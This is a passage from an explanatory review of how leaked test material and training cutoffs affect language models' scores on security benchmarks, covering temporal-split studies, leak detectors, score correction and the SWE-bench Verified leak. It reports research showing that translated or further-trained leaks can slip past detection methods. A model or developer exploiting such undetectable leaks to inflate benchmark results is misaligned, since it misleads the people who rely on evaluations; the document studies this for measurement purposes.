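Labels also change as people learn more. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) tested five older machine-learning detectors with full hindsight and again with only what people knew at the time. Their measured performance differed consistently between the two tests. The researchers left out large language models because a fair comparison would need one model trained on data up to 2021, another on data up to 2022, and so on.

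Even a change in how common each answer is can change a model's score. Suppose a model identifies 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its F1 score is 0.84 on a test where half of the vulnerabilities are being exploited, but 0.59 where only a tenth are, even though the model is equally skilled in both cases.

### Higher scores after the cutoff

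*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, February 2026) reported a small rise. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, three inexpensive models with stated cutoffs between August and November 2023. Half of the 384 vulnerabilities came from before August 2023 and half from after 1 November 2023, so each group was on the same side of all three stated cutoffs.

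The models had to make four judgments that help an organisation decide which flaws to fix first:

- exploitation: whether attackers are already using the flaw or a working example exists
- automation: whether attackers could automate the attack
- technical impact: how much control or damage an attack allows
- mission and wellbeing: how much an attack could harm the organisation's work or people's safety

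Every prompt included the vulnerability's CVE description, so the models did not have to rely on memory alone. Prompts often included other public text too. For example, 256 of the vulnerabilities had material from AttackerKB, a site where security professionals assess flaws.

The researchers used 12 prompting techniques, including plain questions, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. They combined each technique with each model and judgment, which gave 144 F1 scores for vulnerabilities published before the training cutoff and 144 for those published after it. The mean score was 0.393 before the cutoff and 0.437 after it. The difference of 0.044 is not statistically significant at the 5% level (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.093, p = 0.075).

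The table averages the published scores over the 12 techniques. Each cell gives the score before and then after the cutoff.

| Judgment | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.03, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.35 |
| Automation | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.61, 0.64 |
| Technical impact | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.59 |
| Mission and wellbeing | 0.23, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.24 |
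| All four | 0.23, 0.28 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.45 |

Scores rose in 111 of the 144 combinations, so the pattern is more consistent than the p-value suggests. The significance test treats the older and newer scores as unrelated samples, so it counts the large differences between models and judgments as noise. Pairing each combination's older score with its newer one would make the rise look much more certain. But all 144 combinations use the same two groups of 192 vulnerabilities, so most scores would rise together if the newer group happened to be easier. Neither calculation shows whether a different sample of vulnerabilities would give the same result.

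### Conflicting memories or a different sample?

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated information in the training data caused the lower scores on older vulnerabilities. Reports about a vulnerability change as attackers develop new methods and software makers release fixes, so a model may have learned conflicting reports. For a newer vulnerability, it can rely on the prompt alone.

Recall can in principle lower a model's score, if the model's memory of a record is wrong more often than its reading of the prompt. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that recalled answers are always correct.

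However, the researchers did not test the explanation directly. They could not inspect the models' training data, and they did not compare records that had changed with records that had stayed the same. One study they cite found that 17.3% of the code in a training data set had newer versions, but it examined code, not vulnerability reports. They also assume that a model with good training data would do better on older vulnerabilities, but in an open-book test it might do equally well on older and newer ones.

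The mission and wellbeing results suggest that the choice of vulnerabilities in the sample affects scores. The correct answer to this judgment depended on a description of the organisation that the researchers wrote into the prompt, so remembering a vulnerability should not have helped or hurt much. Yet Gemini scored lower on newer vulnerabilities with all 12 techniques, and its average fell by 0.044, the same amount that the overall mean rose.

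The answer key for the other three judgments came from Vulnrichment, a set of labels by the US agency CISA. Its public repository dates from April 2024, at least eight months after the vulnerabilities in the older group became public. Al Haddad and colleagues point out that the labels can be wrong. For example, CISA labeled CVE-2019-2861 as having no exploit, but a public collection of exploits contains at least a demonstration of one. If the labels for older vulnerabilities contain more such errors, correct answers will be marked wrong more often in the older group.

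The researchers also do not report how common each label was in the two groups, and a difference in label frequency could change F1 without any change in skill. Differences in the sample and labels explain the rise at least as well as conflicting memories do, without assuming that the models remember individual records.

### Open-source code, closed-source code and a date split

Dozono and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of dates by using private code. They tested five models on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program whose source code and security reports are not public. For each vulnerability, they gave the model the unfixed versions of all the files that developers had changed to fix it, and asked which methods (blocks of code) needed fixing. The model got credit if it named at least one of the right methods.

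The researchers also split the open-source vulnerabilities by the year of their CVE record, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. The table shows the F1 scores for both comparisons.

| Model | Open source | Closed source | Open source, before 2023 | Open source, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
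| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

All five models did worse on the closed-source code, by about 20 points on average. Average precision, the share of reported flaws that matched a real one, fell from 56% to 34%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini.

Dozono and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that contamination raises scores on open-source code. The result fits that explanation, but the closed-source group comes from a single program, which may be harder to analyse. The groups also differ in their mix of flaws, with access-control flaws making up 71% of the closed-source group and 46% of the open-source group, and injection flaws making up the rest. For access control, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.80 on open-source code to 0.45 on closed-source code. For injection, it rose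 slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, although there were only ten closed-source injection flaws. If contamination caused the drop, it is unclear why GPT-4o benefited from it for only one type of flaw.

A more basic problem is that the date used to split the vulnerabilities is earlier than every model's cutoff. The stated cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024, and of the 19 newer vulnerabilities, 18 have CVE records from 2023 and one has a record from 2024. Those 18 all predate the cutoffs of the two Claude models, and many probably predate the cutoffs of the other three. The comparison is therefore mostly between two groups of vulnerabilities that the models could have learned about.

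The newer group also contains only 19 vulnerabilities. o3-mini found 9 of them, and would have found about 14 at its success rate on the older group. Only three of the 15 comparisons were statistically significant: o3-mini's F1 and recall (the share of vulnerabilities found) and GPT-4o's recall. Dozono and colleagues reasonably call the date results inconclusive. The drop might reflect thinner coverage of recent vulnerabilities in the training data, harder code or chance.

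### Full and post-cutoff scores side by side

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, July 2026) contains about 30,600 Java methods linked to 1,740 CVE records. In its date-based test, which uses records from July 2023 onwards, a model must decide whether each method is vulnerable. For models accessed through an online service, Szolnoki and Antal sampled 200 methods and reported F1 for both the whole sample and the methods whose CVE records appeared after the model's own training cutoff.

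| Model | Stated cutoff | Whole sample | After the cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama-13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | September 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
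| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Six of the eight models scored higher on the post-cutoff methods. Szolnoki and Antal suggest the pre-cutoff methods contain harder vulnerabilities, but they do not test this. CodeLlama's score did not change, presumably because almost nothing in the test is older than its cutoff. DeepSeek-v3's score fell, although Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models scored higher.

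These differences are based on very few methods. About 12% of the full test set is older than GPT-4o's cutoff, or about 25 methods in a sample of 200. For Claude Sonnet 4, 59% is older, so its post-cutoff score probably covers about 80 methods. Only 17% of the methods in the full benchmark are vulnerable, and if the sample has a similar share, a few vulnerable methods could account for all of the differences. Comparing the post-cutoff score with the whole-sample score also understates any difference between older and newer methods, because the whole sample includes the post-cutoff methods.

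JavaVulBench also covers small models that Szolnoki and Antal trained themselves, which removes most of the uncertainty about dates. They trained one version of each model on CVE records from before 2023 and tested it on records from July 2023 onwards. For another version, they split the records randomly, so the training and test sets could both include records of any date. UniXcoder's F1 was 0.446 with the random split and 0.171 with the date split, and GraphCodeBERT's was 0.343 and 0.097. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's was almost the same, at 0.341 and 0.335.

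Besides age, unfamiliar projects could help explain UniXcoder's drop. Its score also fell, to 0.298, when the researchers kept all of each project's code on the same side of the split. Familiarity with a project's code apparently raises the random-split score, and a date split may remove part of that advantage.

### A newer version of a flaw-type test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built CWE-Prediction to test models on vulnerability descriptions they had not seen before. They made it for the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, which introduces a security model from Cisco. In this test, a model reads the description of a vulnerability and names its CWE type. The design follows CTIBench-RCM, a 2024 test with 1,000 questions, but the 3,000 questions in CWE-Prediction come from 2025 CVE records and from GitHub security advisories of 2024 and 2025.

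All 17 models with scores on both tests did worse on the newer one, by 6.8 points on average. The table shows accuracy for seven of them.

| Model | CTIBench-RCM | CWE-Prediction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (Cisco's model) | 75.3% | 70.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 68.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 70.1% | −2.7 |
| o3-mini | 70.8% | 63.2% | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 68.4% | 60.7% | −7.7 |
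| Llama-Primus-Merged | 66.5% | 55.0% | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 47.3% | −5.8 |

With this many questions, most of the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's could be, since the choice of questions alone can move the difference by about 3 points either way.

Memorisation of the older records could explain the drop in every model's score, but so could harder questions. CWE-Prediction covers 263 flaw types and adds advisories from GitHub, which may be worded or labelled differently. Yang and colleagues do not give separate scores for the CVE records and the GitHub advisories, so it is unclear how much the added source matters.

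The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make memory a less convincing explanation. Its training data ends in December 2023, so it could not have learned any record from 2024, the year CTIBench appeared. It still lost 5.8 points, nearly as much as the average model. The evidence would be stronger if Yang and colleagues had reported the dates of the records in both tests. For models with later cutoffs, some of the 2024 advisories may not be new.

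The task is also open-book. The sample question in the report even names the flaw, "Cross-site Scripting", so the model only has to supply the matching number, CWE-79.

### What a drop, no drop or a rise can show

Whether scores drop after the training cutoff can depend on how researchers word their questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed this using mathematics and physics papers from before and after the models' cutoffs. When another model turned the papers' theorems into multi-step problems, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on problems from the newer papers. When the questions instead asked for text removed from the papers' summaries, scores mostly fell. The drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models, and 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others tested on a related collection.

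A similar difference is likely for vulnerabilities. Accuracy should drop more on questions that repeat a record's wording and ask for the last affected version than on questions that require a model to work out the flaw's severity. The published tests mostly require judgments about supplied text or code, so they are not well suited to detecting memory of individual records.

A score that stays level after the cutoff does not show that the training data was free of test material. Zhang and colleagues examined OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which training documents most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the missing-word questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten problems, even though the model had trained on the same papers in both cases.

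*PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on the stages of a simulated attack, found that they did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities disclosed before the cutoff. Its comparison group combines later CVEs with flaws that have no CVE record, so the two groups may differ in more than age. The result suggests that public CVE information did not help much on those tasks, but it is weak evidence about what the models remembered.

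The way researchers plot results can also hide a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on programming problems. For each year, it averaged a model's scores on all problems from that year onwards, and the curves showed no sudden fall. But this kind of average makes a sudden fall look gradual. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from 2016 to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equal numbers each year. The average falls from 56% for 2016 onwards to 50% for 2022 onwards, 47% for 2023 onwards and 40% for 2024 onwards, with no step larger than 7 points.

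When models score higher on newer questions, it is usually a sign that those questions differ from the older ones in some other way, such as being easier or more accurately labeled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that recent papers contain more simple results, which would make the questions easier. For code, Dozono and colleagues suggest that recent programs may look more familiar to models because models helped write them. Al Haddad and colleagues propose that outdated memories could also contribute to the difference in scores.

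A higher score on newer questions does not rule out useful memory either. If a model recalls 20% of the older answers and answers half of the remaining questions correctly, it scores 60% on the older questions. If the newer questions are easier and it answers 65% of them correctly, its score rises by five points even though memory helped it on the older ones.

Models may score lower on newer vulnerabilities because they can't rely on memory, because the questions are harder, or because labelling has changed. Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help separate these explanations. If memory is responsible, each model's score should fall near its own cutoff, whereas harder questions should lower all models' scores from about the same date. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of models with different cutoffs from four developers, partly for this reason. JavaVulBench tests models with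 cutoffs from July 2023 to March 2025 but reports only one overall post-cutoff score for each, so its published results do not show when performance changed.

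## When does leaked test material raise reported scores?

Leaked test material raises a model's score only if the model retains the answer, recalls it during the test and would otherwise have been wrong. Finding a test question in the training data therefore does not prove that the score is too high. In a controlled experiment that leaked 30% of the questions, scores hardly changed when the training data contained one copy of each leaked question, but rose by about 13 points when it contained 64 or more. CWE-Trace, a 2026 test that uses Linux vulnerabilities, found that models did no better on CVEs from their fine-tuning data than on other CVEs. However, these models had barely learned to detect vulnerabilities, so the result is weak evidence about models that have.

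### How test items enter training data

Developers gather training text by copying many web pages, some of which contain test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people soon copy a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) into code repositories, forum posts and other data sets. A developer who excludes the original file from the training data may still include the copies. Answers can also pass from one model to another when a developer trains a new model on an older model's output, a process called distillation.

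Material for a security test can leak before the test is written, because the test draws on records that are already public. Developers fix a vulnerability with a commit, a saved change to the code with a short note about its purpose. The commit contains both the vulnerable and the corrected code, so it shows which version is safe. Release notes and advisories often describe the same change in prose.

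Fine-tuning sets are another source of leaks. Researchers often train vulnerability-detection models on collections such as PrimeVul or MegaVul, which contain many functions from fix commits, each labeled vulnerable or safe. If test developers use the same commits, their test will overlap with the training set even though neither group copied from the other.

Removing the copies is difficult. According to Gan and colleagues, removing duplicates across a whole training collection often took too much computing power for early developers, so they cleaned only the noisiest parts. Newer programs work faster, and some compare the meaning of passages as well as the wording. But a filter that removed every text with the same content as a CVE record would also remove security knowledge that developers want a model to learn.

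### How much a leak can add

Let *q* be the share of test questions that leaked and *u* the share of those that the model recalls. With *g* again standing for its success rate on these questions without recall, the leak raises the score by

*qu*(1 − *g*).

Suppose 60% of the questions leaked and the model would have answered half of those correctly without the leak. Its score rises by 3 percentage points if it recalls a tenth of the leaked answers, and by 30 if it recalls all of them.

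The number of copies of test questions in the training data has a large effect on *u*. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured it with pairs of Hubble models. Both models in a pair have 8 billion parameters and the same training data, except that one also trained on copies of test questions. The other model's score shows what the first would have scored without the leak.

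The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 500 questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table gives the typical error in the score for three tests, in percentage points.

| Test | 16 copies of each leaked question | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common-sense puzzles with two options) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge with four options) | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| PopQA (short questions about facts) | 11.6 | 24.0 |

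With one copy of each leaked question, the error on MMLU was only 1.8 points. With 64 or 256 copies, the error was 13.1 points, which means that the leak changed the answers to roughly 44% of the leaked questions from wrong to right.

The differences between the tests are partly due to guessing, since a leak raises scores less when a model can often guess the answer. Closed-book questions about CVE records are more like PopQA, because they cover obscure facts that a model can rarely guess. A widely copied answer key could therefore raise scores on CVE questions a great deal, although the Hubble experiments did not include any of these questions.

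### Searching for copied text

The most direct way to find a leak is to search the training data for passages from the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention two developers that did this. OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the items in some benchmarks when it evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2.

Only someone with access to the training data can run this search, and it misses translations and rewordings. It can also wrongly flag vulnerability records that share a template. For example, it could flag the newsletter plugin's June 2024 record as leaked when the training data contained only the April record.

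### Testing how probable the text is

Membership inference tests can be run without the training data because they use the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text, which tend to be higher if the model trained on that text. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Another, called Min-K%, averages them for only the least probable tokens, since an unusual name or number is hard to predict for a model that has not seen it. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each point.

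Wei and colleagues checked how often each leak-detection test gives a leaked question a higher score than a clean one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On MMLU, Min-K%++ did so 56% of the time with one copy in the training data, 79% with 16 copies and 100% with 64 or more. The leaks it missed were mostly those that hardly changed the reported MMLU score.

That reassuring pattern depends on exact copies. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on Arabic translations of MMLU questions, then tested them in English. All four models' scores rose, by 2.8 points (Qwen3-1.7B) to 11.3 points (Mistral-7B). Yet Min-K%++, a method for detecting training data, scored the leaked questions higher than clean ones only 33% to 44% of the time, worse than chance.

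Abbas and colleagues ran the same experiment with XQuAD, a reading test that supplies a passage with each question. Two of the models improved, a third showed no steady trend, and Mistral got much worse after training on all the translations. Having seen a question in training helps a model less when the answer is already in the prompt, so leaks probably raise scores less in open-book vulnerability tests than in closed-book ones.

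### Comparing old questions with fresh or reworded ones

If a model has memorized a test's published questions, it should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers wrote a private counterpart to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Accuracy on the new questions was up to 13% lower for model families such as Mistral.

Companies also compare scores on original and reworked questions. *Section 6*, a web page that summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 83.2% on the original questions from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and 85.1% on reworked versions. This suggests that memory of the originals helped little, provided that the reworked versions were not easier.

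Comparisons across training cutoffs have shown that it is hard to make questions about old and new CVEs equally difficult, because a new CVE is a different flaw in a different product. Rewording a question about an old CVE avoids this problem, but a model that has learned the answer as a fact can still recall it. If a model scores equally well on the original and reworded questions, it does not depend on their exact wording, but it may still be recalling the answers.

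To prevent leaks, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions as the numbers a model uses to represent them internally, instead of as text, so that models could answer them but developers could not easily train on them. Even if this worked, it would not protect questions about CVE records, because the records are public.

### Leaks that leave little trace

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) showed that leaked test questions can keep raising reasoning models' scores after the usual signs of the leak have faded. The researchers trained models on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, then checked whether ten detection methods could tell those questions from the other half.

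Leaked test questions raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters by 8.8 points. After further training on other questions, the model's scores were still 7.1 points too high, but the leak was harder to detect. Three simple probability tests ranked leaked questions above unleaked ones 73% of the time on average before the further training and 58% after it. The best detection method, which requires data similar to the training set, fell from 89% to 80%.

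Detection was even harder when the leak came at the end of training, in models that could already reason at length. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from 48.4% to 60.1%, and almost all the detection methods did about as well as guessing. The probability tests flag questions on which a model is unusually confident, but these models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so leaked and unseen questions looked alike.

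The experiments show that finding no leak with these methods is weak evidence that a reasoning model did not train on the test. They used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and do not show that any company has hidden a leak.

### Correcting scores with deliberately added questions

A developer who detects a leak still does not know what the score would have been without it. In May 2026, Wei and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately add randomly chosen test questions to the training data, with a random number of copies of each. Because the developers know which questions they added, they can work out from any other question's Min-K%++ score how likely it is to have leaked.

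Their most complete correction also estimates whether the model would have answered each question correctly without the leak, using a second model's answers as a guide to difficulty. For question *i*, let *mᵢ* be the estimated probability that it leaked and *cᵢ* the estimated probability of a correct answer without a leak. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the model's actual answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The corrected score for *n* questions is

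(1/*n*) Σ [*mᵢcᵢ* + (1 − *mᵢ*)*yᵢ*].

For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including all 30 that are known to have leaked. If it would have answered 15 of those 30 correctly without the leak, its corrected score is 65%. Removing the leaked questions instead would give 50 out of 70, or 71%, which is too high because the remaining questions are easier.

The table shows the corrections' typical errors on MMLU, in percentage points, again with 30% of the questions leaked. In the last three rows, the leaked questions had 64 or 256 copies.

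| Which questions leaked | No correction | Likely leaks count for less | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy questions | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium questions | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard questions | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

When leaks were random and frequent, the full correction removed most of the error. But when only easy questions had leaked, it made the score much less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly without the leak. When only hard questions had leaked, it left an error of 15 points. Leaks of vulnerability questions are unlikely to be random, since famous flaws appear online far more often than obscure ones.

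Ten added questions were enough to calibrate the leak detector, and ordinary Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as questions from the test itself. Estimating how the model would have scored without the leak required several hundred clean questions. The method depends on the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can add questions to the training data. Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies, whereas CVE records also circulate as paraphrases and translations.

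### A confirmed leak in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked solutions and faulty tests as the reasons.

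OpenAI checked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini received only a task's identifier and output the exact new rule for checking usernames, including the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the published examples.

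OpenAI audited the tests for 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions.

These faults made leaked information more useful. The hidden tests for one task from Django, a system for building websites, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which appears in the public release notes. A model that did not remember the parameter could fix the problem properly and still fail the tests. In the formula above, *g* is close to zero for such tasks, so almost every recalled answer adds to the score.

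OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it does not say how much this raised their scores. *Section 6* reports that the pass rates of Anthropic's models stayed stable when the company removed tasks with signs of memorisation, and that Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead. A filter can remove only the memorisation it detects, but the result suggests that leaks do not explain the differences between those models. The evidence that models had seen some of the solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much this raised their scores.

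The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring it, since a leaked benchmark can make rival models look better. But OpenAI also published evidence of leaks into its own model. As of September 2026, the research group Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, although it still maintains its own version with 484 of the tasks.

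OpenAI initially recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, mainly because of faults in their tests and descriptions. A test with fewer leaks can therefore still give misleading scores.

### Linux vulnerabilities from the models' training data

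CWE-Trace tests directly whether models do better on CVEs that appear in their fine-tuning data. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, collected 834 code samples from the Linux kernel, in 417 pairs that each show the code before and after the fix for one CVE. There are 314 pairs from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025, so the researchers could also compare older flaws with newer ones. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security.

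The models had to classify each sample as vulnerable or safe, once with no hint and once with the name of a flaw type to look for. They could also decline to answer, which counted as an error. The table shows the percentage of samples that each of eight models classified correctly without a hint.

| Model | Vulnerable code, up to 2024 | Fixed code, up to 2024 | Vulnerable code, 2025 | Fixed code, 2025 |
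|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 75.9 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 84.4 | 16.6 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 93.6 | 4.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 68.2 | 35.9 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 96.1 | 4.5 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 16.2 | 64.7 | 10.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 36.6 | 4.9 | 29.1 |

Because half the samples are vulnerable, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. DeepSeek-R1 labeled almost everything vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini labeled almost everything safe, so both scored close to 50%. CodeLlama had the highest overall score, 52.1%. Qwen3-4B scored lowest because it declined to answer most of the time.

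Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-32B on each of five collections of labelled code. None of the 15 resulting variants scored above 50.4% overall. Qwen3-4B scored far higher than the 11.9% it had before fine-tuning, but mainly because it declined fewer questions.

Nearly 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the fine-tuning collections. For each variant, the researchers measured how much fine-tuning changed accuracy on these CVEs and on the rest. If the models had memorised the shared CVEs, fine-tuning should have helped more on those. After training on the LineVul collection, Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on the shared CVEs and 36.0 on the others. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both groups. Llama-3.1-8B stayed about the same on the shared CVEs and got worse on the others. That difference would be expected from memorisation, but the pattern did not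 hold across the three models.

### A shared identifier need not mean a shared function

The commit that fixes a flaw may change many functions, and the programs that build fine-tuning datasets often label all of them with the flaw's CVE identifier. Zibaeirad and Vieira found about 51 safe functions for every one that caused the flaw. A model trained on code labeled with a CVE identifier may therefore have seen only harmless code from that commit.

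The way a collection is split into training and test data can have the same effect. For all eight shared LineVul CVEs that the researchers checked, the vulnerable function was in the test data, and the training data contained only safe code. In MegaVul, the shared identifier often belonged to a different function in another part of the kernel.

The test can also present code differently from the training data. CVE-2024-41010 arose because the kernel used a yes-or-no value where it had to keep count. The mistake is visible only when the function that sets this value is read together with the value's definition, which is in another file. CWE-Trace includes such definitions, but a typical fine-tuning collection contains isolated functions. A model trained on the function alone would have had no visible mistake to learn from.

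### The 84% estimate does not add up

Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that about 84% of the 281 overlapping samples contain nothing useful for the model to memorise. The samples come from three collections and probably include some CVEs more than once. Their table shows how many of the samples have the right flaw type.

| Collection | Overlapping samples | Right flaw type | Wrong flaw type |
|---|---|---|---|
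| PrimeVul | 88 | 61 | 27 |
| MegaVul | 144 | 94 | 46 |
| LineVul | 49 | 38 | 11 |
| Total | 281 | 193 | 84 |

The 84% estimate combines 88 samples with the wrong flaw type and all 49 samples from LineVul. Even if no sample is in both groups, that makes 137 samples, or 49% of 281. Eleven of the LineVul samples also have the wrong flaw type, which leaves 126 different samples, or 45%. The table also lists 84 wrong types, not 88. The other four samples, all from MegaVul, are listed as neither right nor wrong. The 84% may have come from mistaking the count of 84 wrong types for a percentage.

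Even 45% is probably too high if the question is only whether code is vulnerable, because a function with the wrong flaw type still has the correct label "vulnerable" and a model could learn the answer from it. The LineVul figure also assumes that all 49 samples are like the eight CVEs the researchers checked. The argument that a shared identifier overstates exposure is sound, but these numbers do not show that most of the overlap was useless.

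### Why the models may have shown no advantage

A leak can raise a model's score only if the model learns something from the leaked example. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested fine-tuned models on a balanced sample from the fine-tuning data, and accuracy was near chance. The models had apparently memorised few of the answers, so memory could do little to raise their scores on CWE-Trace. The result shows that this fine-tuning produced no measurable benefit from leaks, but it does not show what happens when a model has memorised the material.

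The models' strong preference for one answer would also have hidden some of the effect. After training on PrimeVul, Llama-3.1-8B classified 97.8% of the older fixed samples correctly because it called nearly everything safe, so remembering fixed functions could have raised that figure only slightly. Remembering a vulnerable function would have helped only if it overrode the model's tendency to answer "safe".

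The comparison was also too small to rule out a modest advantage. LineVul has 49 overlapping samples, and if each stands for one pair, a five-point advantage is about five more correct answers among 98 pieces of code. Zibaeirad and Vieira report no statistical test of the difference. The kernel's code and fixes are also public, so the models' original training data could have included the CVEs outside the fine-tuning collections. The experiment therefore measures the effect of exposure beyond whatever the models had already seen.

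Asking about flaw types might have revealed more. VDISC, one of the collections, labels five types of flaw. After training on it, two of the models identified the exact type for five more of the 15 older samples with those types than before, and the third did so for four more. So fine-tuning could teach the models labels, though it did not teach them to tell vulnerable code from safe code. But the comparison between shared and other CVEs covers only detection, so it does not show whether the models remembered the types of specific CVEs.

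Most of the models are also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters where the size is public, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and the much stronger models in OpenAI's check could reproduce whole code changes. Leaked Linux fixes could therefore still help a current frontier model, despite the null result from CWE-Trace.

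## Which source do common security benchmarks test?

Most widely reported security benchmarks give the model a question and some answer options but no document, so they mainly test what it learned in training. Others supply a vulnerability's description or code, so the model can use both that material and its memory. Small differences between scores are hard to interpret on both kinds of benchmark. A September 2026 audit of eight security benchmarks found that a single technical setting could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

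### What the model receives

The table groups the best-known benchmarks by the text supplied with each question. CyberMetric, SecEval and SecBench cover general security. CTIBench covers threat intelligence (information about attackers and the flaws they use), and OmniVul covers vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

| Benchmark and task | Text given to the model | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
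| CyberMetric | Question and four options | The fact |
| SecEval | Question and options, sometimes with several correct | The facts |
| SecBench, multiple choice | Question and four options | The fact or definition |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | Question and options | The fact |
| CTIBench, flaw type | CVE description | The matching CWE number |
| CTIBench, severity | CVE description | The meaning of each CVSS rating |
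| OmniVul, detection | File names and code | A judgment about the code |
| OmniVul, identification | File names and vulnerable code, with or without search results | The CVE identifier, if the search results lack it |
| OmniVul, 23 kinds of question | CVE identifier, file names, vulnerable code and search results | Whatever the text leaves out |

### Questions without a document

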